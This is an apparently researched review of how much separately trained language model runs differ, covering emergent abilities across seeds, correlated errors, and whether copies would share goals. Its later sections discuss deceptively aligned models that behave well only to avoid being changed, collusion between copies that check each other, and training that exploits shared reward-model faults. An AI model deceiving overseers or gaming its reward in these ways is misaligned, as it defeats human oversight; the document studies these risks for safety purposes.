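If one kind of context makes up a share w of the text, a run whose average loss is ε above the minimum can have an average KL divergence of up to ε/w from the true probabilities in those contexts. With ε = 0.01 nats, the limit is 0.1 nats for contexts that make up a tenth of the text, but 10 nats for contexts that make up a thousandth.

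For example, suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. Run A gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and run B gives it 0.01. On those tokens, B's loss is higher by ln 99, or 4.6 nats. Averaged over all the text, the difference is 0.00046 nats. The standard deviation of the loss across the 300-million-parameter runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* was 0.0082, almost 18 times as large, so nobody would discover B's failure from its average loss.

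If a kind of context never appears in the training text, w is zero and the loss sets no limit. A run's behavior there depends on how it generalizes from other contexts.

Average loss can be nearly the same even for models trained on different text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) used three separately sampled pools of a billion tokens to train models with 1.5 billion parameters. The standard deviation of the loss across pools was between 0.0002 and 0.0032 nats, depending on the settings. The models presumably learned some different facts despite their similar average losses.

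Similarly, the eight 1.3-billion-parameter runs in *Physics of Language Models* had relatively stable perplexity (a measure based on average loss) on Wikipedia text, but their accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly.

### Abilities that only some runs learn

The clearest evidence on how model size affects such differences comes from small transformers that learn addition. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models from 200 seeds at each size. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40, so a model had to learn a method that still worked on longer numbers. The models wrote their answers from the last digit to the first, which makes carrying easier, and hints in the text marked which digits corresponded.

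At many model sizes the scores were bimodal, with some runs solving a large share of the longer sums and others almost none. As the models grew wider or deeper, more runs passed 20% accuracy, and the average score of those runs also rose. Both changes were mostly gradual, but the most common score jumped suddenly.

A simplified example shows how a gradual change can look like a jump. Suppose that successful runs always score 90%, failed runs always score 0%, and the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes:

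| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score | Seed spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% | 27 |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% | 41 |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 0% or 90% | 45 |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% | 41 |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 27 |

A researcher who trains one model per size sees a score of either 0% or 90% at each size. With these probabilities, there is a 57% chance that the five results show a single jump and a 41% chance that a larger model does worse than a smaller one. The spread across seeds is largest at the middle size, where half of the runs succeed.

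Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change in the distribution itself. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in the other. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes. A single failed run therefore doesn't prove that a model is too small to learn the task.

In a second task, larger models were sometimes less likely to succeed. Models learned to count upward from one number to another and then had to produce sequences twice as long as those in training. As four-layer models became wider, their average score fell and then rose. Successful runs kept improving with width, so the average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Depth also mattered, since one-layer models of every width counted almost perfectly at the lengths used in training but failed on longer sequences.

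### Are the two clusters an artifact of scoring?

Exact-match scoring can exaggerate small differences, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each digit of a 40-digit answer right, it gets 13% of the answers right. Raising the accuracy per digit to 99% gives 67%, and 99.9% gives 96%. Other researchers have argued that many sudden gains in ability are a "mirage" created by such scores, and that continuous measures like loss would show smooth improvement.

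Zhao and colleagues tested this by taking the highest per-digit loss in each answer and averaging these losses over the test. They gave the model the correct earlier digits each time, so one mistake could not cause others. This measure has no pass/fail threshold, and a small change in the model's probabilities changes it only slightly. The scores on the addition task still formed two clusters.

The clusters can remain under a continuous measure because it only guarantees that similar predictions get similar scores, and doesn't create intermediate runs if there are none. A run whose method works at any length gives every correct digit a high probability, whereas a run whose method fails on long numbers gives at least one correct digit a low probability.

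The choice of the worst digit still matters because most digits are easy, and averaging the loss over all of them would hide many failures. The separation was also less clear in the counting task, where the failed runs' losses varied widely.

### Evidence from language models

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output head (which turns internal signals into token probabilities) with random ones, then trained the whole model further on a mix of news text and practice questions for MMLU. They ran 80 random restarts for each setting in the main experiments.

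When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to 0%. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more. With more than 20% MMLU data, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models already scored that well with 10% MMLU data, but in an experiment with 20 seeds per mix, they also formed two clusters at lower shares.

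Guessing among four options should score 25%, so a score near 0% means the model usually failed to produce a valid answer letter. The split therefore mainly reflected the answer format rather than knowledge of the subjects. It also appeared in the models' loss, where a statistical test rejected a single cluster for the smaller models at 10% MMLU data (p < 0.001), but the loss on the general training data formed one smooth cluster.

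The smaller models made two passes over their data and the larger ones made five, so the larger models trained on each MMLU question more often. This extra training, rather than their size, could explain part of their advantage.

Partial reinitialization also differs from full pretraining because all the models of one size kept most of the weights from a single original run. The experiment therefore shows how the seed affects the relearning of a lost skill, but not how much models differ when they learn everything separately.

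Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided this problem by testing the ten separately pretrained Pythia seeds at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model has to continue a sequence of numbers that has started to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Ten runs are too few to rule out occasional failures at those sizes.

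Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied by seed. Two runs can therefore differ during training just because one learns a skill later. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next, so right-or-wrong scoring did not create this sudden change either.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved the task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns. They found similar results for pattern completion and for identifying the indirect object of a sentence.

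In separate experiments on artificial tasks, models with more attention heads learned better. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern, which would explain why larger models succeed more reliably. If each head had a 5% chance, at least one would succeed in 34% of models with 8 heads and 81% of models with 32. The main tests on Pythia used single prompts and simple skills, so they don't establish that the same holds for more complex abilities.

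### How the data mix affects agreement

More varied data can make runs agree even when the amount of data stays the same. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using the same 50 seeds for each data mix. For example, "The girl can read the letter that has arrived" becomes "Can the girl read the letter that has arrived?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front, since "can" is both.

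The two rules give different results for "The girl who can't swim can read". The grammatical rule produces "Can the girl who can't swim read?", while the simpler rule produces "Can't the girl who swim can read?" The rules gave the same result on every training question but different results on every test question. A run that always followed the grammatical rule would score 100% on the test, and one that always followed the simpler rule would score 0%.

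The models were also trained to copy statements, and these statements determined which rule they learned. When no statement had a clause between the subject and its verb, as "The girl who can't swim can read" does, all 50 runs failed to learn the grammatical rule. When every statement had such a clause, the runs strongly favored the grammatical rule. Mixtures of the two kinds produced less consistent results. Some runs settled on one rule and scored 0% or 100%, while others kept fluctuating throughout training. All runs had perfect scores on the familiar kind of question.

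Qin and colleagues then varied how many different sentence structures appeared among the copied statements. Every dataset had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements with an interrupting clause.

| Different structures | Result across seeds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | training is stable, but the runs apply the grammatical rule only to structures they have seen |
| 5 to 20 | many runs fluctuate, and different seeds give different results |
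| 50 or more | the runs reliably settle on the grammatical rule |

With intermediate variety, there were too many structures to memorize but too few to establish a general rule. A similar pattern appeared when 99% of the statements favored the simpler rule. In that case, greater variety in the remaining 1% made the runs settle on the simpler rule, which is wrong for English. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't guarantee that the runs have learned the right rule.

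Zhao and colleagues followed this up with 80 seeds per setting, training twice as long and comparing model sizes. When 90% of the copied statements favored the grammatical rule, the three-layer models' scores formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied their rules more consistently, which made the differences between seeds more extreme, since a run that scored 100% would disagree with one that scored 0% on every test question.

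Some six-layer runs learned the wrong rule even when all the copied statements favored the grammatical one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the statements may not have been varied enough, which would fit the earlier results. These models were trained on artificial sentences, which in the earlier study used a vocabulary of only 72 words. The two groups of BERT models on HANS suggest that models trained on natural text can also split between rules, but those models differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

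### Comparing the suites from 14 million to 7 billion parameters

No study has measured agreement between seeds with one recipe and one set of tests across this whole range. The studies that compare several sizes cover parts of it or use much smaller models:

| Models | Sizes | Seeds per size | Measure | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias (Fehlauer and colleagues) | 14 to 410 million | 5 | KL divergence on ordinary text | runs move back together faster |
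| Pythia seeds (Baherwani and colleagues) | 14 to 410 million | 10 | whether a run learns to continue a repeated sequence | more runs succeed |
| BERT (Zhong and colleagues) | Mini to Large | 10 | answers to MNLI after fine-tuning | disagreement falls only from 10.7% to 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5, partly reinitialized (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | 80 | MMLU with 10% practice data | two clusters become one |
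| Grammar models (Zhao and colleagues) | 3 and 6 layers | 80 | grammatical rule on unfamiliar questions | one cluster becomes two |

The KL result is the strongest evidence that convergence grows with model size, because all the PolyPythias models were trained on the same amount of text. However, the small models were trained on much more text relative to their size, which could still contribute to the result.

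Above 410 million parameters, the best evidence on test scores comes from separate studies that each cover one model size. The eight runs at 1.3 billion parameters varied widely, the three at 3 billion had similar averages, and the ten at 7 billion varied very little across seeds on HellaSwag. These results are only weak evidence that convergence grows with size, because the studies differ in their tests, their batch sizes, how they report variation and what the seed changed. The five runs at 400 million parameters also varied less than those at 1.3 billion, which doesn't fit a simple trend.

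Small batches may be one reason the 1.3B runs varied so much. But *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* found the smallest spread in loss with the smallest batches. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data changed along with batch size, and all the runs compared reused a small dataset, so this result doesn't settle the question.

A small spread in scores is also not evidence of convergence when the scores are near chance. On four of the eight tests that van der Wal and colleagues gave PolyPythias, including ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, models of every size did no better than guessing. High accuracy by itself forces models to agree, so a fair comparison across sizes would examine their mistakes separately.

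Trends are hard to detect because there are few runs at larger sizes. If scores are normally distributed, the spread across three seeds would have to be about one-sixth of the spread across ten before the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

Evidence on the effect of more training data is also mixed. Suzuki and colleagues found that text from different seeds became harder to tell apart as training went from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens. But Madaan and colleagues report that the spread in scores across the 7B runs stayed fairly constant as the models improved, at least on the three benchmarks they tracked over time. Both findings can be true, because predictions can become more similar on average while a benchmark still contains many borderline questions.

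The same ten runs also cannot show whether the timing of a sudden gain depends on the seed, because they ended before their standard MMLU scores rose clearly above chance. The 13-billion-parameter model whose score did jump was trained only once. If its improvement resembled those in the Pythia and Qwen experiments, its score might have jumped much earlier or later with another seed.

### Why there is so little evidence from larger models

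Cost is the main obstacle to comparing seeds at larger model sizes. *Pythia* (2023) trained each size only once and estimates that 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million US dollars in computing. According to *ReScraper*, it is common practice to measure seed variance only at the smallest size. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* has only one run for each configuration at 7 billion parameters.

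*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for nearly all its comparisons at 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters, and describes such repetition as uncommon at this scale. In one configuration at 1.3 billion parameters, training diverged and failed in one of the three runs. The averages for that configuration cover only the two runs that converged, so they don't show what a developer should expect from a new seed.

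Single models offer some indirect evidence at larger sizes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* covers models of up to 12 billion parameters and finds the same general phases of learning at every size. Three simple properties explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word predictions: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how closely its meaning fits the context. These regularities make it likely that different seeds of a large model would also behave alike in broad terms, but they don't show how often the seeds would differ on particular questions.

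Fine-tuning provides some evidence about models with more than 9.7 billion parameters, the size of the largest Delphi models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Accuracy varied more between seeds than it did with any change the study made to the data or training.

All three 35B models reasoned in Greek every time, and their reasoning averaged a similar 132 to 152 words. But the share of questions they failed to answer in the required format ranged from 3% to 41%. Like the Qwen experiment, this shows that learning an answer format can depend heavily on the seed, here in a much larger model. However, the three models shared one pretrained base, and their mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, may itself increase the variation between seeds.

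## Would separately pretrained copies share goals and fail together?

Models pretrained separately with the same recipe would probably fail together much more often than unrelated systems, though less often than copies from a single run. Whether they would share goals is unknown, because no study has tested it directly.

Training several copies could serve as a safeguard because they can check each other. If one copy hides a flaw in some code, another may point it out for a person to investigate. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion between AI systems tends to get harder as their knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse. A new seed adds little such diversity, since the copies still share their architecture and training text. The safeguard therefore assumes that the copies' failures are not strongly correlated.

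### How correlation weakens a second copy

Suppose each copy fails on a share p of cases. Score each case 1 if a copy fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let ρ be the correlation between the two copies' scores. Both copies then fail on a share

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

of cases. If each copy fails on 10% of cases, the results are:

| Correlation of failures | Both copies fail | Share of one copy's failures that the other repeats |
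|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Correlation increases the rate of joint failure by the largest factor when failures are rare. If each copy fails once in 1,000 cases, two independent copies fail together once in a million. With a correlation of 0.5, they fail together about once in 2,000 cases, so the second copy only halves the risk.

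Adding more copies may not help much. Suppose that every copy the recipe can produce fails on the same 5.3% of cases, and that each copy fails independently on 5% of the rest. Each copy then fails on 10% of all cases, and any two have a correlation of 0.5, as in the table. Ten copies would still all fail together on 5.3% of cases. If the difficulty of the cases varies more smoothly (following a beta distribution), the same failure rate and correlation imply that ten copies all fail on only 1.3%. The correlation between pairs therefore doesn't determine how often a larger group fails together. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for one statistical model of errors, in which adding more models need not bring the group's error down to zero if all pairs are equally correlated.

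If two copies both fail but give different wrong answers, their disagreement can still alert someone, so the dangerous cases are those where both make the same mistake. If two copies fail together on 5.5% of cases and make the same mistake in 60% of these, 3.3% of all cases go unnoticed.

### Why kappa is not the correlation of failures

The PolyPythias runs had a kappa of about 0.5 on the science tests. This can't replace ρ in the formula, because kappa measures agreement on all answers, right and wrong, while ρ measures whether the runs fail on the same questions.

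In the earlier example, two runs match on 62.5% of four-option questions, for a kappa of 0.5. Suppose each scores 50%. If they are right on the same half of the questions and choose the same wrong option on a quarter of the rest, ρ is 1. If they are both right on only 31.25% of the questions and both wrong on another 31.25%, always with the same wrong option, ρ is only 0.25.

Kappa can be high for accurate runs even if their failures never overlap. In the earlier example of two runs with 90% accuracy each and 80% agreement, kappa is 0.73, but ρ is −0.11.

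Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that corrects for accuracy. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as kappa, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement between two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For two runs with 90% accuracy on four-option questions, this is 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1)/3, or 81.3%. The two runs that never miss the same question agree slightly less than this, so their CAPA is −0.07. (The full version uses the models' probabilities as well as their top answers.)

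For Meta's ten 7B runs, a rough estimate of ρ itself is possible. If D is the share of questions that exactly one of two runs gets right, then

ρ = 1 − D / [2p(1 − p)]

The runs miss 29.9% of the HellaSwag questions. The spread across seeds implies that D, the share of questions that exactly one of two runs misses, is between 3% and 9%, so ρ, the correlation between their errors, is about 0.8 to 0.9. On ARC-Challenge, the runs miss 60.3% of the questions and D is about 18%, so ρ is about 0.6. By these estimates, a second run would miss at least 85% of the questions that the first run misses on either test.

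Much of this correlation probably comes from questions that are hard for any model of this size. The estimates also depend on the assumption that questions vary independently across seeds, and the runs shared their data order. Still, the estimates suggest that a second run would catch few of the first run's mistakes on ordinary test questions.

### Correlated errors across developers

Models from different developers differ in much more than their seeds, yet their mistakes overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm (71 models) and 42% of the time on a Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models). Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

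On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. Some of the agreement may come from wrong options that almost any model would be likely to choose, or from errors in the answer key.

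Goel and colleagues found a similar trend when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with those from other developers in its group. The mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of the trend. If the same holds for runs of one recipe, training several copies would become a weaker safeguard as models improve.

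These correlations affect how well one model can check another. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models, using the judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge marked another model's mistake as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers, and each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A copy from another seed would probably be a lenient judge for the same reason.

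Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Larger groups of models can fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on two sets of questions:

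| | Mixed questions (480) | Hard questions from MMLU-Pro (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two models' errors | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| All 15 models wrong, predicted from this correlation | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| All 15 models wrong, observed | 3.3% | 3.0% |

The paper notes that this simple comparison overstates the gap, and the observed rates come from only 16 and 6 questions. But the gap remained when the comparison included only one model per provider.

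Training runs that use the same recipe share their architecture, training text and developer, so their failures should generally be more correlated than those of models from different companies. The estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for the 7B runs fit this, although they come from older models and different tests.

### Path dependence and the goals of separate runs

A multiple-choice test can't reveal a hidden goal, so discussion of shared goals has been mostly theoretical. Much of the debate concerns path dependence, which Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training.

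If path dependence is high, the outcome of a training run depends strongly on which circuits (parts of the network that do a particular job) it learns first, and that varies from run to run. If it is low, the data and architecture largely determine the outcome, and later learning replaces the circuits that happened to form early. Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether properties such as a model's "goal" and "deceptiveness" would vary between seeds, but they don't take a side.

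In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) considers three kinds of model that would all behave perfectly in training. The first has exactly the goal its developers intended. The second tries to find out what its developers want and then does it. The third is deceptively aligned: it has some other long-term goal and behaves well only so that training won't change it.

The two views make different predictions about separate runs:

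- **High path dependence:** Some runs could end up deceptive and others not. Deceptive runs could also have different goals, because each would keep whatever rough goal it had when it started to deceive. An honest copy might then expose a deceptive one.
- **Low path dependence:** All runs would end up with essentially the same solution. If one copy were deceptive, the others would be too, and comparing them would reveal little.

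Hubinger thinks training favors deception whether path dependence is high or low. If it is high, he argues, turning a model's rough goal into a long-term one takes only a small change, whereas getting the model to aim at exactly what its developers want is harder. If it is low, training finds the simplest solution, and he argues that a deceptive model can have a very simple goal because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well during training.

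In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk objects to the argument from simplicity. He argues that a deceptive model must also represent what its developers want, or it could not imitate a well-behaved model. An honest model could use the same representation as its goal, so it need not be more complex.

Hubinger's argument also leaves open whether deceptive copies would share a goal. If many simple goals work equally well, different training runs could produce copies with different goals. These copies would all be untrustworthy, but they might have less reason to cooperate than copies with the same goal.

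Hubinger leans slightly toward low path dependence but considers both views plausible. As evidence for high path dependence, he cites the 100 BERT copies whose scores on HANS varied widely. He also cites reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, because the same setup can succeed in one run and fail in another. His evidence for low path dependence includes "grokking", where a network goes a long time without finding a general solution to an arithmetic task and then learns the exact algorithm.

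Later results on pretraining seeds fall between the two extremes. PolyPythias runs learned the same kinds of information on much the same schedule, as low path dependence predicts. But Yang and Park's small models differed greatly in how they generalized after fine-tuning, and their ranking was mostly settled before pretraining ended, as high path dependence predicts. A training recipe may therefore determine some of a model's properties, while others vary by chance.

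*Speculation on Path-Dependance in Large Language Models* (2023), a LessWrong post, suggests that path dependence is low to moderate in pretraining and moderate to high in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, every run trains on the same text, but in reinforcement learning a model generates its own training examples, which can amplify chance differences. For example, if only two of a model's first ten answers are correct and both happen to use British spelling, training may reward the spelling along with the correct answers and make it more common. The post describes itself as highly speculative and presents no experiments.

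### What base models can show about goals

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, has no single character to compare across seeds. It learns to continue text by many writers, so it can continue a miser's diary as readily as a charity appeal. Even if two base models made very similar predictions on both texts, that would reveal little about the goals of assistants built from them.

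Stable dispositions seem to form largely after pretraining. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave personality questionnaires to base models and to models trained to follow instructions. Under repeated prompting, the instruction-trained models gave more consistent results on five of the six traits tested. But the paper also finds that models' descriptions of themselves can differ from their behavior, so similar questionnaire answers from models pretrained with different seeds would be weak evidence that the models share goals.

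Pretraining still influences these dispositions. Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data of two base models and looked closely at two cognitive biases where the original assistants had leaned in opposite directions. Most of the retrained models kept the direction associated with their base model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how training on a narrow set of examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They found that the base model's internal signals on a question helped predict how well aligned the trained model's answer would be.

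All runs of a recipe use the same training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in the pretraining data can shift a model's baseline behavior toward or away from misalignment. A corpus with this effect would expose every copy trained on it to the same influence.

Later training can also give different models the same fault. *Alignment Pretraining* took four models pretrained on different data and fine-tuned them on narrow datasets known to cause broad misalignment. All four became misaligned, including those that had behaved best beforehand. If developers gave several copies the same flawed post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant), different pretraining seeds might offer little protection.

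No published study appears to give models from different pretraining seeds the same post-training and then compare their values or goals. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes close but varies only the post-training seed. It trained three base models on different mixtures of political opinions and measured how often their answers agreed with Democratic positions. Across three seeds, these scores typically varied by about 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the base model and training method.

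*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that models with the same safety training but different pretraining seeds fail to refuse different but considerably overlapping sets of harmful requests.

### A direct test with reward models

The experiment that comes closest to testing learned values across pretraining seeds used reward models. A reward model learns from human judgments to score another model's responses. Developers use the scores to choose responses or to train the other model, so the reward model defines what that model is trained to pursue.

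Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The seed determined each model's initial weights and which sample of the corpus it was trained on, so the runs differed more than runs trained on the same text in a different order. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every model five times, producing 25 reward models per size.

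On familiar examples, the reward models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, they matched human preferences between summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. This was true at every size, for both summaries and helpful answers to users.

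Reward models from other pretraining seeds also gave the chosen responses much lower scores than the reward model that had chosen them. Reward models with the same pretraining seed as that model gave higher scores than those from other seeds, and this gap persisted in larger models.

This disagreement made groups of reward models useful. Eisenstein and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter reward models to choose summaries from many candidates, and a larger reward model compared the results with ordinary summaries:

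| Reward models that chose the summary | Chosen summary preferred |
|---|---|
| One | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

When a separate language model acted as judge, groups with different pretraining seeds again did better on summaries. For helpful answers, the two kinds of group did not differ significantly when choosing among candidates.

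However, the reward models still shared some faults, and training exploited them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to give helpful answers, lists rose to about 50% of its answers, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. This happened with three of the five individual reward models and with the group of five. In the summary task, training with the group doubled summary length. When the goal was factual accuracy, all five reward models and the group favored short summaries with fewer numbers.

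Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the responses far from the examples the reward models had learned from, and that the reward models all made the same error on those unfamiliar responses. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the more general point that averaging reward models can remove independent errors but not shared ones.

This kind of search makes even rare shared failures dangerous. If 1% of possible responses fool both copies, a system that draws 64 responses at random has a 47% chance of drawing at least one of them. If 5.5% fool both, the chance is 97%. When the draw includes such a response, a system that selects for high scores from the two copies will tend to choose it.

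Even models from different developers may not be independent enough to avoid failing together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average judgment of four models from different developers, one of which was the model being trained. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.
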